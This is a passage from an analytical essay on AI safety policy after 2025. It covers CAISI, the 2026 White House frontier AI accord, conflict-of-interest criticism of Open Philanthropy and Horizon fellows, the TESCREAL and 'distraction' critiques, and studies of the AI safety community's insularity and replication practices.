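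Six weeks before the change of government, Buchanan had predicted far more continuity than change, and he was right about the AI Safety Institute. In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House committee on China asked the government to expand the institute's role so that it could study Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). The Trump administration kept the institute, renaming it CAISI the next month. In 2026 FedScoop reported progress on a bipartisan bill to give it a permanent basis in law, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, who two years earlier had called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". Politicians kept supporting government testing partly because they could also defend it as a way to compete with China.

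Export controls remained, but in a weaker form. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official who served in the first Trump administration and the Biden administration said "export controls aren't in vogue". Nvidia's chief executive was by then making deals directly with the president, and a think tank's contacts among officials give it less influence when the president decides such matters himself.

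The 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in state law, including California's, while New York's law created an office to oversee frontier developers. At the federal level, companies made voluntary promises instead. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for later legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

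Researchers had recommended outside audits since at least 2020, but by 2026 so many companies, officials and campaigners supported them that their inclusion in the accord is little evidence of who influenced it. In December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by independent board members by the end of January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Unlike Biden's order, none of the commitments with a deadline requires the companies to give the government their test results.

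## What do critics say about the field's funding, framing and membership?

By 2023 the field had fellows in the Senate and contacts in the White House, and outsiders began to ask who was funding it. Some critics thought its funders were too close to the AI companies. Others objected that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, or that the researchers were too alike to notice their own mistakes.

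### Money and motives

Politico published the best-known criticism of the field's funding in October 2023, in an investigation titled *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows and think-tank researchers who advised Washington on AI, while its main donor and some of its staff had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby supplying foreign policy experts to Congress through a friendly foundation.

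Those named in the article mostly disputed what the facts meant, not the facts themselves.

| Documented fact | Suspicion it raises | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021 | He would profit from rules that held back its rivals | He promised to put any returns into philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Sam Altman led an investment in Moskovitz's software company | The funder has a stake in OpenAI's success | The grant paid for safety work and bought no shares |
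| Luke Muehlhauser, who handled governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board | His grants might favour Anthropic | He had no financial interest in the company |
| RAND received over $15 million in spring 2023, and its president, Jason Matheny, became an Anthropic trustee that September | RAND's advice might suit its donor or Anthropic | RAND's rules bar funders from influencing its findings, and Matheny had no financial interest |
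| A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office came straight from OpenAI | The industry might be writing its own rules | The senator makes his own decisions |

Holden Karnofsky, who then directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Connections like this create a conflict of interest because they give people who are supposed to provide impartial advice or grants a reason not to be impartial, but they do not show that anyone's advice changed.

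The article's sharpest suggestion was that the network's experts supported licensing because it would protect the leading companies. This fits poorly with Anthropic's record, since its co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Altman did support licensing, but Moskovitz's known investment was in Anthropic. Researchers also had their own reason to favour licensing, because they feared a catastrophe.

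Horizon replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page dropped the passage about shared interests.

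Two years later, a follow-up in the Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, gave some support to both sides. Horizon was legally separate from Open Philanthropy, but it still relied on money from Moskovitz and his wife, whose foundation had given it another $11.8 million in 2023. However, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The newspaper asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape a bill on chip exports, but the office did not answer.

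### The Anthropic shares

The criticism changed as Anthropic became more valuable. In September 2026, Crozier argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI while presenting themselves as independent.

A funder's stake in an AI company is a more serious problem for groups that test or rate AI companies than for a historian of arms control, because an evaluator can harm a company directly by reporting that its model is dangerous. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for an evaluator. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the foundation $50 million, about four times what GovAI spent in 2025. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and his wife did, answers the suspicion of greed, but any grants funded from those shares would still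 depend on the share price.

Evaluators also have ties to developers through jobs and friendships. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that people generally handled these ties in good faith, but that the ties created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

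Grants, shareholdings and job moves show that researchers could have a motive to go easy on Anthropic. Showing that this motive had affected an assessment would require different evidence, such as a report that was softened after a funder saw the draft, or a pattern of more lenient assessments of Anthropic than of rivals with similar test results.

Companies spend far more on politics than Horizon does. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, pointed out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times Open Philanthropy's first grant for Horizon's fellows. Much of that lobbying had nothing to do with AI, but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before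 the 2026 midterm elections. Not all of this money was given to oppose regulation, since one of the donors, Anthropic, had endorsed California's law on frontier developers.

The comparison puts the philanthropists' influence in proportion, but it does not answer Stretton's objection, because a senator may regard a fellow as a member of staff, whereas a lobbyist's employer is usually public knowledge. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Critics and supporters of the fellowships agreed that Congress had too few experts.

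### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

In a 2024 article, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized the origins of the field's ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. They traced the movements' ideas about intelligence to early twentieth-century eugenics.

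Torres, who worked on AI safety before turning against it, set out the argument in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Torres argued that profit alone cannot explain why companies try to build AGI, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the goal from these movements. On this account, the people who warn loudest about AGI helped to start the race. Torres also objects that some longtermists count our post-human descendants as part of "humanity", so the disappearance of our species would not necessarily count as human extinction.

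The claim about the companies' origins is plausible, and it is uncomfortable for researchers who hoped to prevent a race. The claim about eugenics is less useful for judging policy, because whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it believed. The origins of the ideas matter more in deciding who should choose what a good future looks like. Torres has a point there, since a few people at Oxford and in Silicon Valley wrote most of the early visions of that future.

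The more practical complaint is that the focus on extreme risks draws attention away from other problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Some prominent people have invited the criticism. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

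Critics also dispute the meaning of "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with a 2024 California bill on mass casualties and other large-scale damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris asked at the 2023 British summit whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not existential for the woman it showed. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that speculation about worst-case outcomes hinders regulation of current harms, and that researchers should instead study how institutions use AI.

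Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another depends on whether total attention is fixed. If a committee plans four hearings on AI and gives one to extinction, present harms get three hearings instead of four. But if alarm about extinction leads the committee to hold eight hearings, three of them on extinction, present harms get five.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks. Those who read warnings of catastrophe remained just as worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public, but weak evidence about Congress,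 where committee chairs have to choose which problems to take up. Hoes claimed only that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both dealt with present harms as well as extreme risks. The critics have a stronger case about company policy. Silva notes that most frontier developers' safety frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination, so a model that treated Black users worse would not trigger any safeguard. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do contain one.

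Research conferences show a similar change of emphasis. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking the share on ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

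These figures do not prove that safety displaced ethics. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a subject whose share stayed the same would also have nearly tripled. Part of the contrast also comes from the definitions, because each paper went into a single category and research on discrimination counted as ethics. A study of racial bias could therefore hardly appear under safety. Safety papers could still have mentioned race in passing, but almost none did.

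The claim that extreme risks are only speculation has become harder to defend. In 2024 the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed doubted that chatbots added much to the danger of biological weapons, because instructions had long been online and an attacker would still need a laboratory. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 did not expect language models to match expert virologists on a test until after 2030, but models had already done so. Ahmed also argued that every hour a legislator spends on one problem is lost to another, and this argument does not depend on what models can do.

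### How the community reproduces itself

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton had already studied the people behind these warnings. They began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was giving large sums to a community that Ahmed knew from graduate school at Berkeley as close-knit but marginal. They examined the projects the fund supported, how outsiders came to join the community, and four activities through which it grows and produces knowledge. Their research centre, Princeton CITP, lists these activities as online community-building, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

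A student might come across the ideas on a web forum, then use 80,000 Hours' career advice and job listings to find work at an AI company or in government. Forecasters attach a date and a probability to the concern. Researchers post their work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Funders use prizes to pay newcomers to answer questions the funders choose. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said that the people she met came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy. She described most of them as earnest and said that not all were effective altruists or longtermists.

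The study concludes that these overlapping groups form one epistemic community, whose members in companies, universities and policy organisations keep its ideas in public debate. Peter Haas, who popularised the term, thought shared beliefs helped experts advise governments. Ahmed and her colleagues worry that the same cohesion protects beliefs from criticism. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. She wanted funding disclosures like those expected of research paid for by the tobacco industry.

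Their account of how the ideas spread is convincing and matches what people in the field say about themselves. It cannot show whether the ideas are true, since a correct belief can spread through forums and fellowships as easily as a false one. The account also describes AI safety as a whole, and it fits governance researchers at CSET or Carnegie less well, many of whom came from security studies or were regional experts.

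Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. In their co-authorship network, a chain of five or fewer collaborations connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would explain, though not enormously so.

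Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics needs qualifying. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, but the figure is still about 53% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 50 best-connected authors, it fell to 13% in the real network and 14% in the relabelled one. Most of the dependence on a few authors comes from the general shape of the co-author network and has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

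### Where the members come from

The field's clearest imbalance is geographic. The main early university centres were all in England or the United States, and Transformer describes AI safety researchers as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many live with, work with and date one another. Washington is a third centre, for policy work. People in Africa, Latin America and most of Asia had little part in writing the field's early agendas, which helps explain why their governments later complained that others had designed AI policy without them.

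Surveys of LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, give some idea of its culture. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 56.5% of users work in computing and 67.1% are atheists. Users choose whether to respond, and many have no job in AI, so these are not figures for governance researchers.

The evidence on gender is mostly anecdotal. Torres said that white men had written almost all of the movement's vision of the future, which is a fair description of its best-known books. Women have since held senior posts in the field, including Helen Toner at CSET and Jade Leung at Britain's AI Safety Institute. Neither observation shows what share of researchers are women. Counting staff by country and gender at the 20 or so largest organisations would take little effort and provide better evidence.

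### Doubts from inside

Some of the harshest comments on insularity come from safety researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said colleagues outside universities had told him they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the fashion for research on the inner workings of models to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and related funders. Both comments appear in Transformer, along with a complaint that newcomers to that research keep rediscovering methods that language researchers already had.

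Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often anyone checks the field's results. None of the ten papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was very small, and only one person coded it. Still, if a quarter of all such papers had been checked, a random sample of ten would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously.

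Those papers were technical, and the problem is harder in governance research because nobody can test how the politics of 2023 would have gone without the think tanks. A reviewer can still check a calculation, look for a missing precedent, or ask whether a proposal would survive in court, and a hostile reviewer is more likely to do so.

### What the field has changed

Researchers have responded most to the complaint about framing. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits critics with pushing AI safety beyond its early focus on alignment, towards technical work on governance and the study of whole systems, including the people who use them. Criticism was probably only part of the reason, since present harms became part of the work of anyone studying chatbots once hundreds of millions of people were using them. Silva did the study of race and AI safety on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety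 & Ethics, an organisation whose name includes both fields.

Funding has changed more slowly, apart from Horizon's separation from Open Philanthropy and the search for more donors. Disclosure is still mostly voluntary. Transformer named its main funder in its article on insularity, but no common rule requires evaluators or think tanks to disclose when a donor's wealth depends on a company they assess.

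The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a conference meant for both the safety and ethics communities, where Roytburg and Miller presented their network analysis. They welcomed the conference as a first attempt to unite the two, but pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
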